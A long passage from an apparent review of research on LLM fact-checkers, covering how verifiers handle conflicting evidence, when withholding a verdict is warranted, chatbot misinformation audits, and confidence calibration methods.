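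These drawbacks matter more outside Xu's sample, where conflicting claims are much rarer. They make up more than half of the sample but only 7.6% of AVeriTeC's development set. Among 1,000 claims with that set's mix of labels, about 76 would be conflicting and 854 settled. If the panel's rates stayed the same, letting any judge impose the conflicting label would prevent about 7 overrides but lose about 94 correct verdicts. That would be worthwhile only if an override did far more harm than a needlessly withheld verdict. Xu's comparison favours combining the veto and threshold, but it weights an override more heavily than any other wrong verdict. On AVeriTeC, the advantage disappears when the two are weighted equally.

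### How far to trust these rates

An override is an error only if AVeriTeC's conflicting label is right, and Xu's attempt to check the labels went badly. Two reviewers independently read the same 20 claims under the same written rules, and Xu reduced their answers to whether the conflict should stand or be resolved. One reviewer thought three conflicts should stand and the other thought two should, with no claim in common. They agreed that the other 15 should not stand, so their agreement rate was 75%, slightly below the 78% expected on average if each had picked that many claims at random. Xu did not carry out the full review and therefore reports every rate relative to the dataset's labels.

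The claims themselves may have been part of the problem, since no rule for weighing evidence can settle a claim that is too vague to be true or false. One person reread all 20 claims without the evidence and judged nine to be that vague. Four gave no time period, and four used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard for applying them.

People can agree about conflicts when the task is better defined. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), seven reviewers screened candidate examples for a set of questions paired with retrieved documents. In 95% of cases, they agreed on which of five types of conflict applied (a kappa of 0.92). Their task was probably easier than that of Xu's reviewers, who had to decide whether a conflict was serious enough to block a verdict.

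The VitaminC results have a different weakness. The paired sentences come from Wikipedia before and after an edit, so many of the conflicts may just be updates. In the Prius example, the lower sales figure is the older one. A judge that relies on the later figure may be reading the evidence correctly, and Xu has not measured how many cases are like this.

The results for an open model can also depend on which service hosts it. Xu sent the same claims and the same prompt to gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services, and the verdicts agreed on only 217 of 279 claims. On the conflicting claims, the model gave a one-sided verdict 48% of the time on one service and 39% on the other. That gap is as large as some of the differences between models, although some of it could be due to chance because Xu did only one run on each service.

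The direction of the main result probably holds despite these problems. All four judges took a side on many claims where the annotators had not, even though the judges' instructions were written to prevent this. But the exact rates could change considerably if careful readers relabelled the 150 claims.

### Resolving a conflict or reporting it

Researchers, like Xu's reviewers, disagree about whether a verifier should work out which side is right or show the reader that the sources conflict.

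The argument for resolving conflicts is that some sources are more reliable than others. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from international football because of President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A search returned two opposing pages, one from the BBC and one from Mehr News Agency, which a media-rating site lists as untrustworthy. If a verifier reported every such disagreement as a conflict, one unreliable page could prevent a clear verdict.

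To study such cases, Ge and colleagues built a dataset called CONFACT. They took claims that fact-checkers had rated clearly true or false, turned them into yes-or-no questions and retrieved ten web pages for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. Ge and colleagues then tested three open models with and without descriptions of the sources, taken from the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check.

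The descriptions helped a little. When the models answered directly, adding the descriptions raised the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" from 66.1 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 and from 70.8 to 73.1 for Mistral. This average is a fairer measure than accuracy because the correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 questions. A program that always said "no" would be right 79.5% of the time, more often than most of the systems tested.

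How a system used the ratings also mattered. Removing pages from poorly rated sources before the model read them left Llama's score almost unchanged, but the score fell to 62.3 when automatic estimates filled in the missing ratings. Ranking passages partly by source credibility usually lowered scores too. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible source may not have the most relevant passage, and that removing misleading pages also removes the contrast that helps a model recognise misinformation. They recommend giving the model the source descriptions when it answers and asking it to reason about them.

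CONFACT shows that knowing about sources can help when a claim has a definite answer. It can't show that a verifier should have resolved Xu's 150 conflicts, because Ge and colleagues left out every AVeriTeC claim with the conflicting label. It also doesn't allow for cases in which withholding a verdict is correct. Four researchers who tried 20 of the claims often answered "unsure" and were right only about half the time, whether or not they had the source ratings. That could mean they were too cautious, or that the pages didn't settle the question.

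Xu also groups *ECon* with research on resolving conflicts, but *ECon* mostly shows how badly models resolve them. For that paper, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write short passages supporting different answers to the same question, such as two different winners of a television modelling contest. They gave 120 conflicting pairs to Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet and sorted the responses by hand. Haiku picked an answer without a reasonable explanation 38% of the time and Sonnet 24%. Both did so more often when they had favoured one of the answers before reading the passages (46% against 35% for Haiku, and 28% against 21% for Sonnet).

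Cheng and colleagues consider an unexplained choice the worst response. They prefer that a model point out the conflict and decline to answer, or present both answers as acceptable. They think that even choosing based on the passages' reliability is risky, because the model's own knowledge may bias its judgment. Both models are old. The passages were also invented, so there was little to base a choice on. Still, the result shows that a model can choose an answer without grounds for doing so.

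*Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) argues that responses should show conflicts between sources. Its dataset, NatConfQA, turns claims from two fact-checking collections into questions with several answers, and annotators marked which pairs of answers conflict. For example, sources may give the warming caused by greenhouse gases as 0.45°C or 0.8°C, and a good response reports both figures and says that the sources disagree.

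Eight models reported between 38% (GPT-4o) and 68% (o3) of the conflicting pairs when the prompt only asked them to answer. Telling them to look for conflicts raised the scores by 8 to 28 points. As in Xu's experiments, the instruction also had a drawback. It lowered the quality of answers to questions without conflicts by up to 5.5 points.

Nachshoni and colleagues also examined 160 responses from four models and found errors in half of them. In 42% of the faulty responses, the model gave only one of the conflicting answers. In 17% it merged them into something vaguer, for instance by averaging two numbers, and in 13% it invented information to reconcile them. The last two kinds of error are easy to miss when a verifier returns only a label, because the label may look reasonable even if the explanation behind it is made up.

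A system can also take a side and explain why it is uncertain. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, which measures a model's uncertainty from the probabilities of the possible verdicts. CLUE then uses the model's attention to find pairs of phrases in the claim and evidence that the model connected. A second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three most important pairs guide a written explanation of where the uncertainty comes from.

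In a study by Sun and colleagues, twelve people ranked explanations for 40 claims. A CLUE explanation came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Random ranking would put one first 67% of the time, because each comparison included two versions of CLUE and one ordinary explanation. The participants also agreed with one another only moderately or poorly. Still, unlike a confidence score alone, an explanation that names the conflicting passages gives readers something to check.

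Studies of how people label text give another reason to report disagreement. Xu cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that people keep disagreeing about what a text implies even when researchers collect more ratings or vary the context. They argue for comparing models with the full range of human judgments instead of a single label. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) reports a kappa of only 0.361 for agreement between annotators in a dataset of about 11,000 claims based on search queries. For 6,248 of the dataset's roughly 100,000 passages, some annotators chose "supported" and others "refuted".

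Datasets often remove such disagreement before anyone uses them. Under AVeriTeC's guidelines, the people who settled disputes had to add or clarify evidence until a new reader would reach a conclusive verdict. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), "supported" or "refuted" takes precedence over "not enough information" when annotators differ, because those labels come with evidence. This rule makes sense if one annotator found a passage that another missed, but it also means that a verifier gets no credit for recognising that careful readers could disagree.

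*DeepFact* (2026) reviewed 29 cases in which a verifier disagreed with the labels of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. In 12 of them, the evidence did not justify the dataset's label. Experts could not settle another 7, and they sided with the verifier in 4. By this count, the verifier was clearly wrong in only the remaining 6.

But readers may disagree even when sources do not conflict, because one reader was careless or the claim is vague. *VeriTrail* (2025) reviewed disputed labels and found both plain mistakes and reasonable differences in interpretation. Its annotators could also choose "conflicting evidence with no clear resolution", but did so for only 1.6% of labels. The material was different from AVeriTeC's, but the option's wording probably also lowered the share, since it excludes any conflict that a reader can resolve.

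### When time, scope or source quality justifies a side

The two positions are easier to reconcile when we know why the sources disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) sorts the search results for 458 questions into five groups and proposes a response for each group.

| What the sources contain | Questions | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer | 161 | Give it plainly |
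| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Report both sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the recent source |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the inaccurate source |

In 182 cases the answers really were incompatible, and outdated or false information explained 67 of them. In the other 115, the right response was to report both sides. Cattan and colleagues chose the questions partly because they were likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions do not describe ordinary searches. But a verifier that always resolved conflicts, or always reported them, would have been wrong in many of these cases.

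A verifier can justifiably side with the later of two sources when both describe the same thing and the later one updates or corrects the earlier one. For example, the number of known planets outside the solar system keeps growing, so a later count can replace an earlier one. But the verifier also has to consider the date of the claim. If someone claimed years ago that Prius sales were below 5 million, today's higher figure doesn't show that the claim was wrong at the time. *CAAFC* (2026) describes a system that weighs two pieces of evidence by how recent they are relative to the claim and how directly and fully they address it. Its choices agreed almost perfectly with the majority choice of three human annotators (kappa = 0.98). The date of a web page is not enough on its own, because a new article can repeat an old figure.

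A claim's scope justifies a one-sided verdict when it shows which evidence applies. Thorne and colleagues found passages both for and against 15% of the claims in their set, usually because the answer depended on place or time. One claim, that the legal drinking age is 18, is true in Britain and false in the United States. If the claim mentions Britain, the American law is irrelevant and the verdict is "supported", but if it names no country, choosing one would be a guess about what the speaker meant. Similarly, "refuted" would be the right verdict on the face-mask claim if it were limited to healthy people. As it stands, the verdict depends on whether a general claim about masks should be read as including lung patients.

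Source quality most clearly justifies taking a side when there is a specific reason to doubt what a source says about the claim, such as a maintenance log showing that the Aldmere tram's door sensors were broken. A source's general reputation is weaker evidence, and people sometimes misjudge it. CONFACT's annotators rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources that the rating site had marked unreliable. Reputation also doesn't help when two sound studies reach different results.

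In any of these cases, a verifier can give the reason for its verdict and mention the evidence it set aside. For the face-mask claim, it could report that the evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but describes a possible risk for some lung patients. Readers would then know that "refuted" does not cover those patients.

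## Verifiers that withhold too often, and what readers make of it

A verifier over-abstains when it withholds a verdict even though the evidence settles the claim, as the pipeline of Pavlíček and colleagues did on 33 of 293 claims. The largest counts of withheld verdicts come from tests in which researchers gave models no evidence, only claims that professional fact-checkers had already settled. Withholding a verdict in such a test may be excessive caution, or it may accurately reflect that the model lacks the information to judge the claim.

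### Claims that models declined to judge

In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. They told the models to answer "true" or "false", or "no verdict" if they could not decide. The published accuracy figures must cover only the claims that a model judged true or false, since GPT-4o scored 73% despite giving no verdict on 43% of the claims. The table converts these figures to rounded shares of all claims.

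| Model | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34% | 30% | 37% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model when it answered, but GPT-3.5 gave more correct verdicts in total. For every hundred claims, GPT-4o made about 10 fewer errors than GPT-3.5 and withheld about 26 more verdicts. By Chow's reasoning, GPT-4o is the better choice if a wrong verdict is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a missing one. The editor who equated one printed error with five claims passed to a colleague should therefore prefer GPT-4o. Withholding verdicts helped Mixtral very little, since it declined more than a third of the claims and was still wrong on nearly half of the others.

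The models were right to decline some claims. All five returned "no verdict" on an Italian headline in the dataset, "How much Italy and Europe spend on immigration", which asserts nothing, though the fact-checkers labelled it "mostly true". GPT-4o declined a Turkish claim that the economy grew twice as fast under single-party governments as under coalitions. The fact-checkers had rated that claim false, and the other four models called it true. But GPT-4o also declined a true claim about a 40% rise in Serbian farm exports, which Mixtral got right.

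Saju and colleagues then tested the models on 3,033 newer claims, from August 2024 to February 2025. GPT-4o's no-verdict rate rose to 52% and GPT-3.5's doubled to 35%, as one would hope when models are asked about events after their training. GPT-4o still gave verdicts on 917 of 1,970 claims about events it should not have known of, and it is harder to explain why 84% of those verdicts were right. Saju and colleagues suspect that models judge partly by tone and plausibility. A tendency to answer "false" would also raise accuracy, since most fact-checked claims are false.

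### Cautious large models and confident small ones

Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, again without letting them search. Three of the four prompts imitated an ordinary user pasting in a claim and asking, in the same language, whether it is true. The fourth told the model to act as a professional fact-checker. GPT-4o was right on up to 89% of the claims it judged, but it sometimes answered less than 40% of the time. The smallest model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, answered up to 88% of the time but was right on only about 60% of the claims it judged. Qazi and colleagues liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill tend to overrate themselves.

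The comparison assumes that the answer rate measures confidence, but the way replies were coded makes that doubtful. Annotators filed any reply containing "probably", "possibly" or "partly" under "other", together with outright refusals. "This is probably false" therefore counted as an abstention, although it tells a reader a good deal. The large models may seem more cautious partly because they hedge their wording more.

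Larger models do not always answer more often or more accurately. In the results of Saju and colleagues, the small Llama 3.1 answered more often than the large one and was also more accurate when it answered. Qazi and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, only with the fact-checker prompt. It answered 72% of the claims and got 84% of those right, or about 60 correct verdicts, 12 wrong ones and 28 abstentions per hundred claims. It cost $88.75 per thousand claims at November 2024 prices, compared with $2.22 for GPT-4o and less than 10 cents for the smallest models. All of these models are now old and prices have fallen steeply since, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

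Language and region changed the answer rate too. Models answered less often in Spanish, Hindi and Portuguese than in English. On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave a verdict 27% of the time and the smallest Llama 82%. Qazi and colleagues also compared 1,000 claims about the Global North with 1,000 about the Global South, broadly the developing countries. Answer rates for the South were 22% to 28% lower for the larger models and about 12% lower for the two smallest Llamas. Several models, including those two Llamas, were also 6% to 12% less accurate on the Southern claims they did judge. GPT-4o's drop of 4% could be chance. A newsroom in Lagos that can afford a large model would get noticeably fewer verdicts than one in London when checking local claims. With a small model it would lose fewer verdicts, but more of those it got would be wrong.

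### What a search adds

An obvious way to help a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true is to let it look things up. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) measured how this changes how often a model withholds a verdict and how often it gets one wrong. They had GPT-4o write 47 news stories, each with at least one falsehood, and split the stories by hand into 697 claims. They then asked GPT-4o to check the claims, first from memory and then with the top five results of a Google search.

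| | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 349 (50%) | 493 (71%) |
| Wrong | 33 (5%) | 92 (13%) |
| No assessment | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |

On balance, the search reduced abstentions by 203 and added 144 correct verdicts and 59 wrong ones. About 29% of the extra verdicts were wrong, compared with 9% of those the model gave from memory. The editor from the earlier example would have been slightly better off without the search.

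All of the gain came from false claims, where correct verdicts rose from 201 to 371 out of 532. With search, correct verdicts on the 165 true claims fell from 143 to 111, while wrong verdicts rose from 4 to 24 and abstentions from 18 to 29. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 errors to irrelevant search results, 27 to bad reasoning, and the other 10 to searches that found nothing. There were 114 such empty searches, and GPT-4o still gave a verdict after 74 of them. Yao and colleagues suggest that an empty list of results prompts the model to guess "false", which is another case of treating missing evidence as disproof. The guess was usually right here because three quarters of the claims were false.

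Subject matter had a large effect even before the search. No sound assessment was reached for 39% of claims from national or international news stories, compared with 80% of claims from local stories. Nearly nine in ten of these failures were abstentions, though how many were excessive is debatable. For example, one claim was about a free rave in a park in Watertown, Massachusetts, and a model with no record of the town's events has little basis for judging it.

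Better evidence can ease this trade-off. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models received each claim along with summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The best set-up reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts) of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The gain is large, but a model given a summary of a published fact-check often only has to match the claim to it and repeat the verdict, and new claims have no published fact-check to summarise.

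### Public chatbots since 2024

Chatbots for the general public have changed in much the same way. In 2024 they often refused to discuss whole subjects. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* (2024) found that, before the British election of July 2024, Google's Gemini often declined to answer questions about it, while ChatGPT and Perplexity generally answered. Such refusals follow from the company's policy on elections, regardless of how good the evidence is.

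NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) documents how these refusals disappeared. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests the leading chatbots on false claims from the news and sorts their replies into three groups. The table also includes results for June from NewsGuard (2025) and for July from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

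| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The headline was that false answers had nearly doubled. Correct debunkings also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard's (2025) press release gave a broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures and fell from 49% to 35%. Overall, the chatbots improved if a non-answer is more than about 55% as bad as a repeated falsehood, and otherwise they got worse.

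NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots began to search the web, stopped declining to answer and trusted unreliable sites. This fits Yao and colleagues' controlled results, but the audits cannot isolate this cause because the models and the claims also changed. The monthly figures vary widely, with the false-answer rate rising from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025, too quickly to reflect a steady trend in the technology. Each audit tests only ten false claims, and according to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard words each one three ways: neutrally, as a leading question, and as someone with malicious intent might. One unusually difficult claim can therefore move the average by up to ten percentage points. The averages also hide differences between companies. Mistral's chatbot, for example, repeated falsehoods 37% of the time in both years. The decline in non-answers is a more reliable finding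 because it continues through all four audits. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate of repeated falsehoods at just over 28% for January 2026.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a joint test by the American broadcaster and NewsGuard. In July 2026 they asked six chatbots about 15 falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and the chatbots debunked them about three quarters of the time. This can't be read as a rise from the 65% in the table, because the test used a neutral and a leading question for each falsehood but no malicious version. It also left out domestic rumours and four of the ten companies in the 2025 audit.

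NPR also scored replies differently, counting one as a debunking only if it was accurate at the start, analysed the claim or its sources correctly somewhere in the body, and reached the right conclusion. It called mixed replies "muddled" and treated them as failures. NPR had no category for non-answers, so a chatbot that declined to answer would have failed along with one that repeated the falsehood. The result therefore cannot show whether refusals have come back.

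NPR also looked at the AI summaries above search results, which can withhold a verdict by not appearing. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Microsoft's Bing showed one for fewer than half. Bing's summaries failed to debunk the falsehood most of the time. After NPR sent Microsoft the failures, those searches no longer produced a summary. A user who tries them now sees an ordinary page of links, with no sign that a summary has been withheld.

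For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, mostly about ordinary information that people need, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. It scored the answers on accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Models often gave reliable answers, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. However, several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. This error is closer to overcommitment than to excessive caution, because it leaves out a caveat. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had published fact-checks on it.

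### How readers take a withheld verdict

Readers draw conclusions about a claim even when a fact-checker withholds its verdict. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested this effect in a randomised experiment with true and false political news headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not make participants significantly better at telling true from false, whereas seeing fact-checks written by people did. Part of the reason was that participants believed false headlines more when ChatGPT had said it was unsure about them. Because this effect rests on the few false headlines that ChatGPT did not identify, other headlines might give a different result.

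People expect a fact-checker to call out a plain falsehood. If it labels a wild headline "unproven", they may naturally infer that the story has some truth to it.

Readers can be right to treat "unsure" as a sign that a headline is true. Suppose a checker labels 90% of false headlines "false" and the other 10% "unsure", and labels half of true headlines "unsure". A true headline is then five times as likely as a false one to be labelled "unsure". By Bayes' rule, a reader who started at even odds should think a headline labelled "unsure" is about 83% likely to be true.

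The same verdict from another checker means the opposite. In the study by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o working from memory failed to assess 11% of the true claims and 56% of the false ones. Of the 315 claims it left open, 94% were false, compared with 76% of the whole set. With search results, it failed to assess 18% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones, so an abstention gave almost no information about whether a claim was true. A reader who sees only "cannot assess" cannot tell which kind of checker produced it.

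A fuller wording that explains the doubt might help readers. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 participants in *Show me the evidence*. Each participant judged eight claims using an AI system that showed a verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents they could open. One version explained the uncertainty, using the CLUE method of Sun and colleagues to point out where passages agreed or conflicted. Another explained the verdict, and a third only restated the verdict and percentage. Participants then chose between using the system's prediction and doing more research. Participants in a pilot had instead been asked whether the claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the system.

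Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful thing on the screen, whichever version they saw and whether or not the system was right. Those given a written explanation consulted the evidence less, but turned to it when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. They found explanations most helpful when the system was correct or highly confident, which is when readers need the least help. Many participants also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although Warren and colleagues had deliberately removed the sources' names.

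However, this system always answered true or false, so its readers saw doubtful verdicts but never a withheld one. The same is true of a shorter wording that Warren and colleagues cite from earlier work, an answer that opens with "I'm not sure, but...". It made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but the doubt applied to an answer they had been given, whereas "unsure" on a false headline leaves them with only the headline. Neither experiment compared "unproven" with a label such as "we found no evidence for this", so neither shows which wording would have prevented the effect that DeVerna and colleagues observed.

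The placement of a caveat probably matters too. In NPR's test, Meta AI was asked about a claim that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but does little for people who must first scroll through the falsehood. Readers may also skip links to sources. In an earlier question-answering study that Warren and colleagues describe, participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, which is one reason to show the source passages next to the verdict.

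## Confidence scores and sufficiency checks as grounds for withholding

A verifier may withhold a verdict because its confidence score is low or because a separate check finds that the evidence doesn't settle the claim. A confidence score takes little extra computation, since it comes with the verdict or from a few repeated runs. A sufficiency check usually needs more model calls, but it can detect when high confidence comes only from the model's training and not from the evidence.

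### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, such as 85%, along with its verdict. This works even with commercial models whose internal workings are hidden. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models this way. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than random guessing with calibrated confidence.

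Stated confidence also changes too little with difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were overconfident on logic problems but underconfident on one task that allowed a 20-year margin of error, where they stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. They also tended to round their confidence to the nearest 5%, so raising a threshold from 0.91 to 0.94 may change few decisions.

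Developers can also read confidence from token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of "True" and "False" and uses the totals as a score. The score depends on where the verdict appears, because a verdict written after an explanation only repeats the explanation's conclusion, as happened in Xu's test of gpt-oss-120b. Token probabilities can also be worse calibrated than stated confidence, as they were for every model in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a study of models that moderate online content.

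A third source of confidence scores is agreement across several answers. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) combines it with token probabilities. The model explains a claim several times assuming it is true and several times assuming it is false. A second model then measures how often the two sets of explanations contradict each other. If the first model has reliably learned that Australia's capital is Canberra, it will write "Canberra" even when prompted to assume that the capital is Sydney, so its explanations agree. But vague explanations also seldom contradict each other, so high agreement can also come from a model that has learned very little about the subject. When agreement is high but the token score is low, the system therefore searches for the missing fact before it answers.

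The token score in this method can overstate confidence. It is normally the gap between the total probabilities of "true" and "false", but it becomes 1 whenever the two most likely tokens are spellings of the same verdict. Suppose "True" has a probability of 30%, "true" 25%, "False" 24% and "false" 21%. The totals are 55% for "true" and 45% for "false", so the gap is 0.10, but the score is 1.

### An internal signal for "neither"

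With an open model, researchers can also examine the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a sentence. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. Earlier probes for truth had only two outputs, so they had to classify every statement as true or false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third output to true-or-false probes, for statements that use invented names. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some were true, some were false, and some used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-way probes often confidently classified these last statements as true or false, even with an added step that let them reject unusual cases. A probe trained on all three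 groups separated them much better and also worked better on subjects outside its training data.

The models did not always use this information in their answers. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters to choose a label, it chose "false" too often. Xu similarly found that models did not always report the conflicts they recognised.

Using the signal to withhold verdicts would require several further steps. The "neither" statements all contained made-up names, so the probe may detect unfamiliar words rather than a lack of support. The models also had no evidence to read, whereas the incomplete Aldmere packet mentions the tram on every page and lacks only one figure. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether a signal affects the model's output by shifting the activations along the direction for "true". This raised the probability of correct continuations more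 than that of random ones, but they did not run the same test for "neither".

### How closely confidence matches accuracy

Three studies from 2026 report expected calibration error for true-or-false judgements: the one by Wang and colleagues, Yang's *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, and *Rethinking LLM Verification* by Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues. *Rethinking LLM Verification* had models judge the answer options of medical exam questions.

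| Model | Material | Confidence from | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 95 general claims | Stated number | 0.010 |
| GPT-5.4 from memory | The same 95 claims | Stated number | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.5 from memory | 3,996 medical answer options | Stated number | 0.085 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | Scientific claims (SciFact) | Stated number | 0.235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | Scientific claims (SciFact) | Tokens and agreement | 0.129 |
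| GPT-4o-mini from memory | Claims that combine several facts (HoVER) | Stated number | 0.394 |
| GPT-4o-mini from memory | Claims that combine several facts (HoVER) | Tokens and agreement | 0.208 |

The table can't be used to rank the models because they were tested on such different material. GPT-5.4 got 92 of Yang's 95 claims right from memory, so it could have reached a calibration error of almost zero by stating 97% every time. Comparisons within one dataset are more informative. Combining token probabilities with agreement roughly halved the error for both older models, but the remaining errors of 13 and 21 percentage points are still too large to assume that a verdict just meeting a threshold of 0.8 has about an 80% chance of being right.

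GPT-5.5's confidence was fairly close to its accuracy on average, but was a weaker guide to which judgements were correct. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect judgement, the correct one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

An overall calibration figure can also hide large differences between classes. In *Safety-Flag*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a calibration error of 0.030 on harmful content but 0.730 on harmless content, which it often flagged by mistake. A verifier that answers "refuted" too readily could likewise look well calibrated on false claims but be badly wrong about true ones. The figures in the table are not broken down by verdict, and none comes from a test in which the evidence was known to be insufficient.

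### Two fact-checkers that may withhold

Yang's system, Evidence Chain Evaluation, lets the model decide when to withhold a verdict and sets no formula or threshold for that decision. GPT-5.4 has up to eight rounds to search the web, search two collections of scholarly papers or run code. It then returns "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", with a confidence and a label for the kind of source it relied on.

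The test set had 57 true and 38 false claims from eight fields, including medicine, history and mathematics. The system answered 89 of the 95 claims (93.7%) and got 87 of those right (97.8%). The same model with an ordinary web search answered all 95 and got 93 right. Both made two errors, so the system made no fewer errors than the web search version despite withholding six verdicts. Compared with GPT-5.4 working from memory, the system made one fewer error but gave five fewer correct verdicts.

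Yang sees the withheld verdicts as caution about weak evidence, because in five of the six cases the system had labelled the sources as web pages, news or forums. But it had given the same label to the sources for most of the other claims. The test also could not have shown that caution was useful, since it contained no claims for which withholding was correct.

The system's calibration scores were also worse than the plain search's, but much of the difference comes from how Yang scored "uncertain" verdicts. Yang counted each one as a 50% probability, which adds 0.25 to the Brier total, so the six "uncertain" verdicts contributed 1.5 of about 3.66. Over the 89 answered claims alone, the Brier score would be about 0.024, close to the plain search's 0.021.

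In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) instead calculate confidence from the evidence. A language model splits a scientific claim into conditions that must all hold and marks the critical ones. For a claim about a treatment, the conditions might concern the patients, the treatment and the outcome. A smaller model compares each condition with every sentence of evidence and records the highest scores for support and contradiction. If the evidence contradicts any critical condition, the verdict is "refuted". If it supports all of them, the verdict is "supported". Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough evidence".

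The system's confidence is the largest gap between the support and contradiction scores for any critical condition, and the system returns no verdict when that confidence is below a threshold. For a claim with one condition, scores of 0.95 for support and 0.05 for contradiction give a confidence of 0.90. Scores of 0.95 and 0.95 give zero, as do scores of 0.02 and 0.02, so the measure cannot distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. It also gives a correct "not enough evidence" verdict the lowest possible confidence when the packet contains no relevant evidence.

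The results are weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Accuracy on SciFact was about 40% with each of the six language models used to split the claims. In one control experiment, the system skipped the comparison with the evidence and returned "not enough evidence" for everything. It scored 100%, which is possible only if every claim tested had that label. The full system therefore gave a definite verdict on about 60% of the claims when it should have withheld one. Dropping the least confident fifth of its verdicts reduced the error rate only to about 51%.

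On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, dropping the least confident fifth of answers raised the error rate for all six models, from 51.5% to 56.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that withholding low-confidence answers greatly reduces error, but the average over the whole risk-coverage curve suggests that this happens only when models answer a much smaller share of the questions.

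### Errors avoided and answers lost

Ranjan and colleagues ran the same medical questions with and without the option of answering "unknown", which shows the downside of offering it. The models had to judge each answer choice either from memory or solely from a reasoning trace, a written chain of medical facts that came with the dataset.

GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" on 2.1% of the options from memory and 3.2% with the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 0.3% to 3.6%. The trace also made the models more accurate on the options they did judge, with GPT-5.5's accuracy rising from 89.7% to 96.0%. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that well-structured evidence makes models withhold more selectively.

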